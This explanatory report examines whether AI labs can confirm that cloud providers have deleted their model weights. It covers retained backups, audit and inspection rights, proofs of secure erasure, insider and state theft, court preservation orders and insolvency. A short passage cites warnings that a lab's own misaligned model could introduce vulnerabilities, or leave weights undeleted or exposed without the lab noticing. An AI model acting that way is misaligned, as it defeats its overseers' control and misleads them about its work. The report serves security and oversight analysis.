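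Even complete logs would record only access, so they would not show a backup that survived for years unopened. If someone carried a drive out of a data center, the evidence would be in Google's physical security records, not in Access Transparency. Google keeps surveillance video for up to 30 days, so if the lab first asked about a missing drive months later, the video would be gone, though other records, such as electronic card-reader logs, might remain.

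### Deleted files that came back

In January 2017, users of the file storage service Dropbox began finding folders in their accounts that they had deleted years earlier. One user, alex b.35, described a folder that had returned with its files intact, in *deleted folder re appeared after a couple of years*. Dropbox was supposed to remove deleted files permanently within 60 days, but it had kept some for as long as eight years, according to Fortune's *Dropbox Didn’t Actually Delete Your ‘Deleted’ Files* (2017).

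A Dropbox employee explained in the same forum thread that the files had inconsistent metadata, the information a storage system keeps about each file. Engineers had therefore quarantined the files and excluded them from permanent deletion until someone could fix the metadata. When the engineers fixed it, they accidentally restored the files to their owners' accounts. Dropbox said that nobody had access to the files in the meantime.

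The quarantine was a sensible precaution against deleting the wrong data, but the files stayed there for years because nobody finished deleting them. Users found out only because Dropbox made a second mistake during the repair. Otherwise, Dropbox would have deleted the files without telling them, and they would probably still believe it had done so within 60 days. Fortune noted that Dropbox had recently moved most of its infrastructure from AWS to its own machines. Some of the "deleted" files were older than that move, so Dropbox may well have copied them from Amazon's data centers to its own.

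In a more recent case, Nancy Guthrie, an Arizona woman, was reported missing on 1 February 2026, and someone had removed the Google Nest camera at her front door. The county sheriff said there was no video because the camera had no paid subscription and the data had been overwritten, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Google's documentation gave customers without a subscription only about three hours of recorded events, according to Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026). On 10 February, the FBI released video from the camera, which its director, Kash Patel, said investigators had recovered from "residual data located in backend systems."

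Google didn't immediately explain how this was possible (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026, *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected*). The article quotes Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports, who compared such video to an email in the trash and said investigators could still retrieve it if they reached the company before it was overwritten. That would also fit Patel's statement in July that delays in involving the FBI might have cost investigators valuable doorbell footage (Moorman, 2026, *Nancy Guthrie case*). So some video may have survived for days while the rest disappeared.

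The Nest case is weaker evidence about deletion than the Dropbox case. Nobody had asked Google to delete the video, and an official statement quoted by TechRadar said it might only have been "inaccessible." Nest is also a consumer product, so its storage may work differently from Google Cloud's. Still, the sheriff's analysts investigated and wrongly concluded that the data was gone, and a lab would have no better view of Google's systems than they did.

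Neither customer discovered the surviving data from a log or an audit report. Outsiders have found other leftover data by looking for it, as Context's testers did on reused disks. Most surviving copies are probably never discovered, so the absence of publicly known failures is weak evidence that a provider deletes everything on time.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Large providers offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether the provider's security controls worked over a period, often a year. A control is a procedure, such as erasing every retired drive and logging the result. Google promises a new report every year for the services on a published list. A lab that stores weights in a newly launched service should check that the service is on the list.

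An auditor testing the control on retired drives would typically get a list of all the drives retired during the period and pick a sample. The auditor then asks for evidence about each sampled drive, such as the erasure log, and notes any exceptions in the report. The sample size depends on the control and the auditor's judgment, but for a frequent task it may be only a few dozen.

A sample of that size can reveal a control that nobody follows, but it is likely to miss rare failures. If one deletion in every 1,000 fails and the auditor checks 25, the chance that the sample includes at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^25, or about 2.5%. The auditor would have to check about 3,000 deletions for a 95% chance of finding one. Even if one in 100 failed, a sample of 25 would miss the problem more than three-quarters of the time.

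When software carries out a process, an auditor may check its configuration and test only one or two cases, assuming that it treats every file alike. Dropbox's software deleted ordinary files but skipped those with faulty metadata, so a test on an ordinary file would have found nothing wrong. Very large checkpoints, split into thousands of pieces, could also be unusual enough for a deletion system to mishandle.

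A clean report is therefore good evidence that the provider's deletion process works, but almost none about any particular file, because the auditor almost certainly never looked at the lab's 2 terabytes. The audit period may also end before the deletion is complete. If it ended on 30 April 2027, that year's report would cover the lab's deletion command but not the expiry of the last backup at the end of June. The lab would have to wait another year for a report covering the expiry, and might no longer be a customer when it came out.

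Records about individual drives would be more useful. Google logs the erasure of each retired disk under its serial number. This doesn't help a lab using a storage service, because the lab never learns which disks held its file. A lab renting bare-metal servers, however, can usually read its drives' serial numbers, so it could record them and later ask for the matching erasure results. Google doesn't promise to share these results in its standard terms, so the lab would need to negotiate for them.

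### When a lab can inspect for itself

Google's standard addendum lets customers conduct audits, including inspections, only if privacy law requires Google to allow them. Otherwise, the customer may "conduct an audit" by reading Google's certificates and SOC reports. An older version allowed inspections only where European data protection law applied. The current one covers any applicable privacy law, including US state laws, but this doesn't help a lab that stores only weights containing no personal data.

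A lab that also stores users' conversations in Google Cloud has a better argument. European law would then apply to some of its data, and the audit clause lets it verify Google's compliance with "its obligations under this Addendum." Those obligations include deleting all customer data, personal or not, within 180 days, so the lab could argue that an inspection should cover its weights too. But the wording also supports a narrower reading, and Google could reply that it has to allow only the inspection that privacy law requires, which would cover only the personal data.

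A lab with a right to inspect must still agree with Google in advance on the start date, scope, duration and confidentiality rules, and Google may charge a fee based on its costs. The clause doesn't specify what happens if they can't agree.

Google can also reject an outside auditor who is unqualified, not independent or "a competitor of Google." The lab then has to choose another auditor or do the audit itself. The clause gives Google no similar right to reject the lab's own staff, even if the lab competes with Google's AI models, as Anthropic does. In practice, Google would probably use negotiations over the audit's scope to keep a competitor away from the details of its storage systems and from other customers' data. The lab might see more if it sent an accounting firm that Google trusted, but then it would have to rely on that firm's judgment.

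Another problem is that the audit right ends when the addendum expires. Suppose a lab that has left Google suspects on day 250 that a backup survived, and asks to inspect. Google could answer that it finished deleting on day 180, so the addendum and the audit right have expired. To show that Google was wrong, the lab would need evidence it could probably get only from an inspection.

AWS gives customers weaker audit rights. Under the addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, a customer exercises any legal right to an audit by instructing AWS to carry out the audit it already performs at least once a year. AWS chooses and pays the auditors, and the report is AWS's confidential information. The customer can ask for a different kind of audit and may end the agreement if AWS refuses. AWS's general addendum, as quoted by the software company itemis, has much the same clause.

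AWS picks the auditor, so a lab cannot send a competitor. The right to leave is of little use to a lab that has committed tens of billions of dollars to the provider, and of no use to one that has already left. The sovereign cloud's data processing addendum covers only personal data, and it ends with the main agreement, when the weights may still be awaiting deletion.

These are standard terms, and a large lab can negotiate better ones. OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's security goes well beyond either clause while the contract lasts. But all these rights let a lab look for leftover copies, and failing to find any doesn't prove that the provider deleted them all.

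### Why a search can't prove that every copy is gone

A provider can prove that it still has a file. The lab asks for a calculation that depends on randomly chosen parts of the file, and only someone who has those parts can answer correctly. Cryptographers have designed efficient versions of this test, called proofs of data possession, which work even if the lab has kept no copy.

Deletion has no equivalent test. A provider that secretly kept the lab's file can respond to any request exactly as if it had deleted the file, so the lab cannot confirm deletion through any series of requests.

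Physical inspection has a similar limit. An inspector can establish that one drive contains only zeros, but a copy could be on another drive, on a tape or in another country. An encrypted copy also looks like random data to anyone without the key, so the inspector could find one and not recognize it.

A lab that kept the only encryption key on its own hardware has to account for that key, but not for every encrypted copy. It still has to worry about any readable copies made while the model was running.

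### Proofs of secure erasure

There is one situation in which a machine can prove that it has erased something. If its memory has a fixed size, and it can show that other data fills all of it, there is no room left for the old data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) turned this idea into a protocol for small devices such as wireless sensors.

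In the basic version, a trusted computer generates enough random bits to fill the device's memory and sends them to the device. The device overwrites its entire memory with them, then sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit correctly must have used its whole memory to store them. This holds no matter how much computing power the device has.

Returning everything is slow, so the researchers had the device return a message authentication code instead, a short fingerprint that depends on both the data and a secret key. The key is the last part of the random data and is at least 128 bits long. Because the key arrives last, the device can't begin the calculation until it has received everything, so it has to store everything. If the fingerprint needed no key, a cheating device could update its calculation as the data arrived and throw the data away.

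The device can save more time by fingerprinting only some blocks of its memory, which the trusted computer chooses at random after the device has stored the data. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is wrong and the computer checks *t* blocks, it detects the cheating with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*. In the paper's example, 1% of the blocks are wrong and the computer checks 512 of 5,120, so the formula gives about 99.4%. The paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake.

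In a test on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest of three fingerprint methods took another 28 seconds.

A lab could try something similar on a bare-metal server before returning it. To fill a server that has eight 8-terabyte drives, the lab would have to send 64 terabytes of random data, which would take about 14 hours at 10 gigabits per second. It couldn't save time by sending a short seed and having the server generate the data, because the server could then regenerate any part on request and use the space to keep the weights.

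The check would be quick because weights are so large and a thief needs nearly all of them. The 2-terabyte example file would take up about 3% of the server's storage. If the server had kept the file instead of storing the random data, a check of 512 random blocks would miss this less than once in ten million tries. A sensor would need a more thorough check, because it has to be free of even a tiny piece of malicious code.

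For their protocol, Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and they note that proofs of this kind are generally impossible if someone has. But a provider owns its hardware and can modify it. Even an unmodified solid-state drive has spare memory that the lab can't fill. If the server's drives had as much spare memory as the drive in NIST's example, the total would be almost 9 terabytes, enough for four copies of the file.

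The device also has to be cut off from outside help. Otherwise it could keep the weights, send the random data to an accomplice, and get the answers back from there. Every software-based protocol up to 2019 relied on this isolation, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) calls this requirement the main limitation of the existing methods. Newer protocols relax it by timing the device's answers, since answers from a distant accomplice would arrive too late.

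Timing works well against an attacker on the other side of a city. In a data center, the accomplice could be a server ten meters away, and a signal takes about a tenth of a microsecond to travel there and back through fiber. Ordinary network delays vary by much more than that, so the lab would probably have to connect its own equipment directly to the server it is testing, or unplug that server from everything else.

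The method doesn't work for a storage service, because the "device" would be the provider's entire stock of drives and tapes, and filling it with random data would destroy every other customer's files. A successful proof also shows only what a machine contains at that moment, so a machine would pass even if someone had copied the weights from it to another machine the day before.

### Research on AI models and data centers

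Researchers working on machine unlearning try to make a model forget some of its training data, for instance because a person has asked a company to remove their information. This is a different problem from proving that a model has been deleted. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which deals with clients who keep a personalized model on their own devices, proposes a cryptographic proof that the client has changed the model as agreed and that later answers come from the changed version. The paper leaves proof that the earlier version was erased out of scope because an archived copy may remain on the device, and it describes secure deletion as a separate hard problem.

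*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) finds that the outputs of a model trained in the usual way can't show that the training data is gone, because the information can remain in the model's earlier layers. The experiments didn't include language models. Outputs are even less useful to a lab that deletes a whole model, because a backup copy produces no outputs.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write that even high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no built-in log that outsiders can trust, because whoever controls the server can reset or forge the chip's counters. They propose timing how long the chip takes to solve puzzles that need a lot of computing or memory. A chip that is busy with something else, or that has to fetch data from slower memory outside the chip, should answer late.

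A lab might use such puzzles to check whether a supposedly idle cluster was still running its model. But Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as rough indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also would not detect a copy of the weights stored on disk, because it takes up no chip memory.

A lab can get stronger evidence before it hands over the weights than after it deletes them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting very valuable models, calls for AI chips that support remote attestation, so that a lab can check a chip before sending it sensitive data. A physical attack like the one in *TEE.fail* could undermine this evidence.

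Research on international AI agreements offers the most direct answer to the problem of copies made before erasure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a data center and recording a fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint, demand the data behind it, and have a separate facility check whether that data was allowed to leave. The system aims to make smuggling results out through the tapped wires infeasible, including by hiding them in signal timing or message headers.

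If a lab combined these taps with a proof of erasure for every machine in the cluster, it would have evidence that the machines were empty and that the weights hadn't left over the network. This is far from current practice. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and a provider would have to let the lab or an auditor tap its network. The method would be practical only in a data center that one lab rents as a whole, since other customers would object to having their traffic fingerprinted.

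Taps also can't detect a drive that someone carries out of the building, so the lab would need evidence about the building's physical security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could easily verify that a data center is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but that the much higher security needed for weights may be harder to verify. The taps would also have to be in place before the weights arrived, so a lab couldn't add them once it had decided to leave.

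## Who could obtain weights that await deletion, or stop the deletion

A lab that can't prove its weights are gone has to consider who might still reach them. Suppose it deletes the 2-terabyte example file from Google's Cloud Storage on 1 January 2027. For the first week, the easiest way to steal the file is to restore it with a stolen administrator password. After 8 January, the password is nearly useless, and the file is within reach only of people inside Google's systems, whether employees or intruders, and of courts and governments that can give Google orders.

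The table shows how the threat changes under Google's default recovery period and typical timings.

| Days since deletion | What a thief with the lab's account could do | What someone inside Google's systems could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Restore the file and copy it | Restore the file, or get the storage service to decrypt it |
| 8 to 60 | Pose as the lab and ask support staff for help | Recover the file from active systems, if its keys still exist |
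| 61 to 180 | Almost nothing | Recover the file from a snapshot, with a working key |
| After 180 | Nothing | Nothing, unless Google missed a copy or had to keep one |

A request to support staff could work, since a Google employee once offered to try restoring a deleted bucket, but the request would need several levels of approval.

If an insider copies the file from the provider's backup, the lab is unlikely to notice, because the lab's logs don't record it. Copying a live file through the lab's account may leave a strange request or 2 terabytes of unexpected traffic in those logs.

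### Five classes of attacker

In 2024, the American research organization RAND sorted potential thieves of model weights into five classes, from weakest to strongest. The first class is amateurs, and the second is professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third is crime syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the world's leading hacking organizations, most of them state agencies, and the fifth covers those organizations' top-priority operations. RAND paired each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop most attackers of that class. The proposed SL5 standard for AI security is named after the highest level.

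Once the recovery period ends, deletion almost entirely removes the threat from the first two classes, amateurs and opportunists. They depend on stolen passwords and badly configured accounts, neither of which gives access to a provider's internal backups.

It does much less against the other three. A provider employee who can read backups belongs to RAND's third class, but is already inside defenses that would stop most outsiders in the fourth class. A state agency could recruit that employee, or break into the provider and use the employee's account. The agency would probably do so only if the leftover copy was easier to reach than a live one, or if no live copy existed.

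### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Labs haven't always made clear whether they promise to defend their weights against a provider's staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. For the company's more dangerous models, it used a set of protections called the ASL-3 standard.

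Under that standard, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and employees. The standard excluded state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders," defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

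The LessWrong post that accused Anthropic of probably breaking this promise argues that the corporate espionage teams should include any team working for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since these are corporations with reasons to want a rival's model. With a senior executive's approval, such a team could walk up to a machine running Claude, alter the access records, or secretly redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Few computers can protect their data from someone who can open the case. The post argues that if Anthropic's defenses wouldn't stop this, Anthropic wasn't meeting its own standard.

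Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and makes no exceptions for any provider. He declined to discuss specific partners, and he didn't explain how Anthropic would stop an executive at the company that owns the machines.

A second Anthropic employee at first answered that the threat was out of scope, because people with authorized access at a provider are insiders too. The post's author thought that almost nobody would read "insider" that way, and estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies were authorized to access the weights, and said he had meant only people who were. On that reading, Anthropic did promise to resist a technician who can touch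 the machines but has no authority over the weights. The employee thought Anthropic was keeping that promise, though he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

By the end, the two sides mostly agreed that an ordinary data center technician was in scope. They still disagreed about whether a technician, or an executive directing one, could get the weights.

The wording better supports the post. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" as one reason the company excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, which suggests it had its own staff in mind.

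It is harder to say whether a cloud provider's staff are technically able to obtain the weights. Another participant in the discussion pointed to AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, which AWS says gives its staff no way to log in and read customers' data. An outside security firm examined the design and found no gap that undermined this claim. The post's author replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. *TEE.fail*, an attack on protected processors, supports this reply, but it was carried out with time and privacy that a technician in a busy data center might not have.

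The post also assumes that if a provider offers Claude in a region, the weights are in that provider's data centers there. That may not be true of Microsoft's Foundry, because Anthropic ran the model itself when the service began.

Nobody in the exchange thought such a theft likely. The author estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within the next year, and about a 50% chance that at least one had a team capable of it. A critic replied that the theft would be a felony and that the damage to a company like Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

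That argument was about machines running Claude, and the policy's wording fits leftover copies even less well. The exclusion covered people with access to systems that *process* weights, but a backup administrator has access to systems that *store* them. Read literally, the policy counted the administrator among the threats Anthropic had promised to resist, even though Anthropic can do almost nothing to protect a copy it has already deleted.

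### Anthropic's current policy and its warnings to investors

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version no longer lists which attackers are in scope. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or fully automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

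Anthropic's new policy recommends that labs defend their most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers, but companies that follow a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights." If such a regime covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the recommendation wouldn't require Anthropic to defend its weights against these providers. No such regime exists yet, so for now they would still count as threats.

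The recommendations also cover malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, whom Anthropic describes as employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. A cloud provider is a contractor in the ordinary sense, but a lab applies the measures Anthropic lists, such as an internal usage policy and compartmentalization, to its own staff.

The policy sets no deadline for deleting old weights, but it requires a senior official to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. That official could insist on a deletion clause before Anthropic sends any weights.

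Anthropic (2026) describes more specific controls in plans dating from October 2024. Staff would need a colleague's approval and a hardware security device to get temporary access to weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders. These controls protect copies that Anthropic manages. Fake weights in a storage bucket could expose a thief who came in through the customer's account, but not someone reading the provider's drives directly.

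The S-1 that Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing calls model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the filing's references to China. The risk factors in such filings are weak evidence of how likely a danger is, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's risk factors take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

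Leftover copies of weights are partly protected because finding one lab's file in a giant snapshot on an unfamiliar system is slow, tedious work. AI agents that can do such work would remove some of that protection. Anthropic reports that a Chinese state-supported group used its Claude Code tool in 2025 to attack about 30 targets, including major technology companies, and got into a few. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns that misaligned behavior by its own models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. If one of those models also managed storage, it could delete too little or leave the wrong people with access, and a lab would have trouble noticing either.

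### How many copies are waiting

If a lab deletes copies at a steady rate, the number awaiting deletion at any moment is at most

N = r × T

where *r* is the number of copies it deletes per day and *T* is the deletion window in days. A lab in the middle of training might delete one old checkpoint every day as it saves a new one. With a 180-day window, up to 180 copies would be pending. Counting only the weights, at 2 terabytes each, that is 360 terabytes. With the training state included, it is 2,520.

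The table gives the same calculation for other windows. For the two windows that depend on key destruction, the calculation assumes that each checkpoint has its own customer-managed key and that the lab destroys the key when it deletes the file.

| Window | Days | Copies pending | Weights pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's limit for ordinary deletion | 180 | 180 | 360 terabytes |
| Google's default schedule for destroying a key | 75 | 75 | 150 terabytes |
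| Google's typical time for active systems | 60 | 60 | 120 terabytes |
| Google's fastest schedule for destroying a key | 46 | 46 | 92 terabytes |

These are upper bounds, because the formula assumes that every copy lasts for the whole window, and many wouldn't. If each checkpoint exists for a week before the lab deletes it, a monthly snapshot would contain only seven. If Google also takes the full 60 days to clear its active systems, and only monthly snapshots last longer, the 60 most recently deleted checkpoints might all survive. Four monthly snapshots would hold about 28 of the 120 deleted before them. The total would then be 88 copies, or 176 terabytes, about half the maximum. If Cloud Storage files never enter Google's internal backups, the total falls to 60 copies.

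The formula also counts each checkpoint once, no matter how many replicas and snapshots contain it, and covers only one provider. A lab that trains in one cloud and archives in another has to add the results for both.

The risk doesn't grow in proportion to N, though. The same defenses protect all 180 copies, so an intruder who can read one can probably read many, and needs only one valuable copy. The risk depends more on how long at least one valuable copy remains, and in how many separate systems.

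During training, old checkpoints add very little risk, because a thief with access to the provider's storage would take the newest checkpoint instead. It is live in the same cloud, better than any of the deleted ones, and easier to find.

Leftover copies matter more once the live copies are gone or harder to steal. If the lab has moved to another provider, the leftover copies may be the only ones the old provider's staff can reach. The lab may also have deleted a model because it was dangerous, or kept only a version trained to refuse harmful requests and deleted an earlier one that would answer anything. A thief could then get something from the leftover copy that no live copy offers. Leftover copies may also be easier to steal if the lab has since tightened security around its live models, because the old copies keep whatever protection they had before.

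If a model serves customers for two years and then waits 180 days for deletion, the wait adds roughly 2.5% to its total risk of theft, assuming that a leftover copy is one-tenth as likely to be stolen in a given year as a live one. The one-tenth is a guess, based on far fewer people being able to reach a leftover copy. If a leftover copy were just as likely to be stolen, the wait would add about 25%.

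### When a court orders a company to keep data

A legal order can delay deletion well beyond any of these periods. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The requirement to preserve newly deleted conversations lasted until late September, more than four months later, and OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved.

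That order concerned users' data, not weights, but it overrode the wishes of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The same could happen to a cloud customer if its provider were sued. The order didn't affect customers who used OpenAI's models under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A short deletion window protects a lab in the same way, because a provider can't preserve weights it has already deleted.

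Weights themselves can be evidence. The *Times* asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporated its articles, which makes those models relevant to the case. In US courts, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even before a judge orders anything, and covers data it controls on rented machines. A lab facing such a suit may therefore have to keep old models it would rather delete. It would have difficulty arguing that this is a hardship, because storing all 90 of the example's full checkpoints costs about $25,000 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

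The best-known orders about models have instead required companies to delete them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a company with a photo storage app, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Under an order like that, the deletion window is a legal problem as well as a security one, because the company is responsible for copies that only its provider can remove.

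Suppose a court ordered Google to preserve the example file on day 100, when it survived only in backups. Google could stop overwriting every snapshot that contained the file, but this would also keep other customers' deleted data. It would more likely restore the file from a snapshot and store it separately. This would create a complete, labeled copy, which is much easier to steal than blocks scattered through a backup. If the lab had already destroyed its key and Google's key backups had expired, the copy would be unreadable. If the lab destroyed its key after learning of the order, it would be destroying evidence.

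### Government demands and the duty to give notice

US investigators can stop deletion without going to a judge. Under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on access to data held by online services, they can require a provider to preserve records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days, and renew the request for another 90. They need a warrant or other legal process to obtain the contents. If a request covering the example file reached Google on 29 June 2027, the day before the last backup should expire, and was later renewed, Google might have to keep the file until 26 December.

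The lab might not find out that a government has demanded its weights. AWS's customer agreement allows it to disclose a customer's content to comply with a binding government order, and AWS promises to notify the customer unless the law forbids it. CoreWeave has a stronger duty to OpenAI, which includes giving written notice before it discloses data and helping OpenAI seek a court order to protect the data. Neither company can give notice if a judge has ordered it to keep the demand secret.

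The notice clauses in the AWS and CoreWeave contracts cover access and disclosure, and a provider that just keeps a file does neither. Read literally, the clauses let either provider obey a preservation request for months without telling the customer. This wouldn't break CoreWeave's zero-retention promise to OpenAI either, because that promise is subject to applicable law. A lab that wants to know about such requests should ask for a notice clause that also covers preservation.

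AWS's promise to give notice may also end when the agreement does, because it is one of the security and privacy terms that AWS does not list as surviving termination.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed global export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customer access to the models and restored it after the government lifted the restrictions, CTB with Zhou Zhou reports. As described, the restrictions limited who could use the models and didn't require anyone to keep or hand over a file. Anthropic also warns that people of certain nationalities may need authorization to access its technology or source code, even inside the United States. If similar rules covered weights, a lab could delete its copies abroad, but the provider's backups there might last for months. A foreign technician who opened one could create a legal problem for the lab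 as well as a security problem.

A government in conflict with a lab might go further. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks that stand out in the S-1. A government that took over a lab would get its live models and have little use for old backups. Leftover copies would matter more if the lab had deleted a model to keep it from the government, because officials could then seek the copies from the provider.

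### Unpaid bills and insolvency

An unpaid bill can interrupt deletion without anyone intending it. If a provider suspends a lab's account for nonpayment, the lab may be unable to delete its files, old versions and snapshots. It would then have to wait for the provider to close the account and delete them, and AWS publishes no deadline for that.

If the lab goes bankrupt, its weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. A US bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from taking control of the company's property, and a provider that erased the weights could face a claim that it had destroyed an asset. A cautious provider would pause deletion and wait for instructions. The lab's managers would probably need the court's permission to destroy a valuable model, and the court might prefer to sell it to the highest bidder for the creditors' benefit.

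Leftover copies are more worrying when the provider goes bankrupt, because deletion takes working machines and people to run them. Nirvanix, a cloud storage company, told customers in September 2013 that they had about two weeks to move their data, and filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. A lab could probably copy its weights out in two weeks, but it would have much more trouble confirming that a shrinking staff had erased every backup.

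If the cloud provider went bankrupt, the lab's deletion clause would still exist, but a bankrupt company can often stop performing its contracts and leave the lab with a claim for money. Lenders might also take the servers and sell them. The encryption keys for CoreWeave's local drives would disappear when the power went off. Shared storage and backup tapes keep their data without power, and whether a buyer could read it would depend on who still had the keys.
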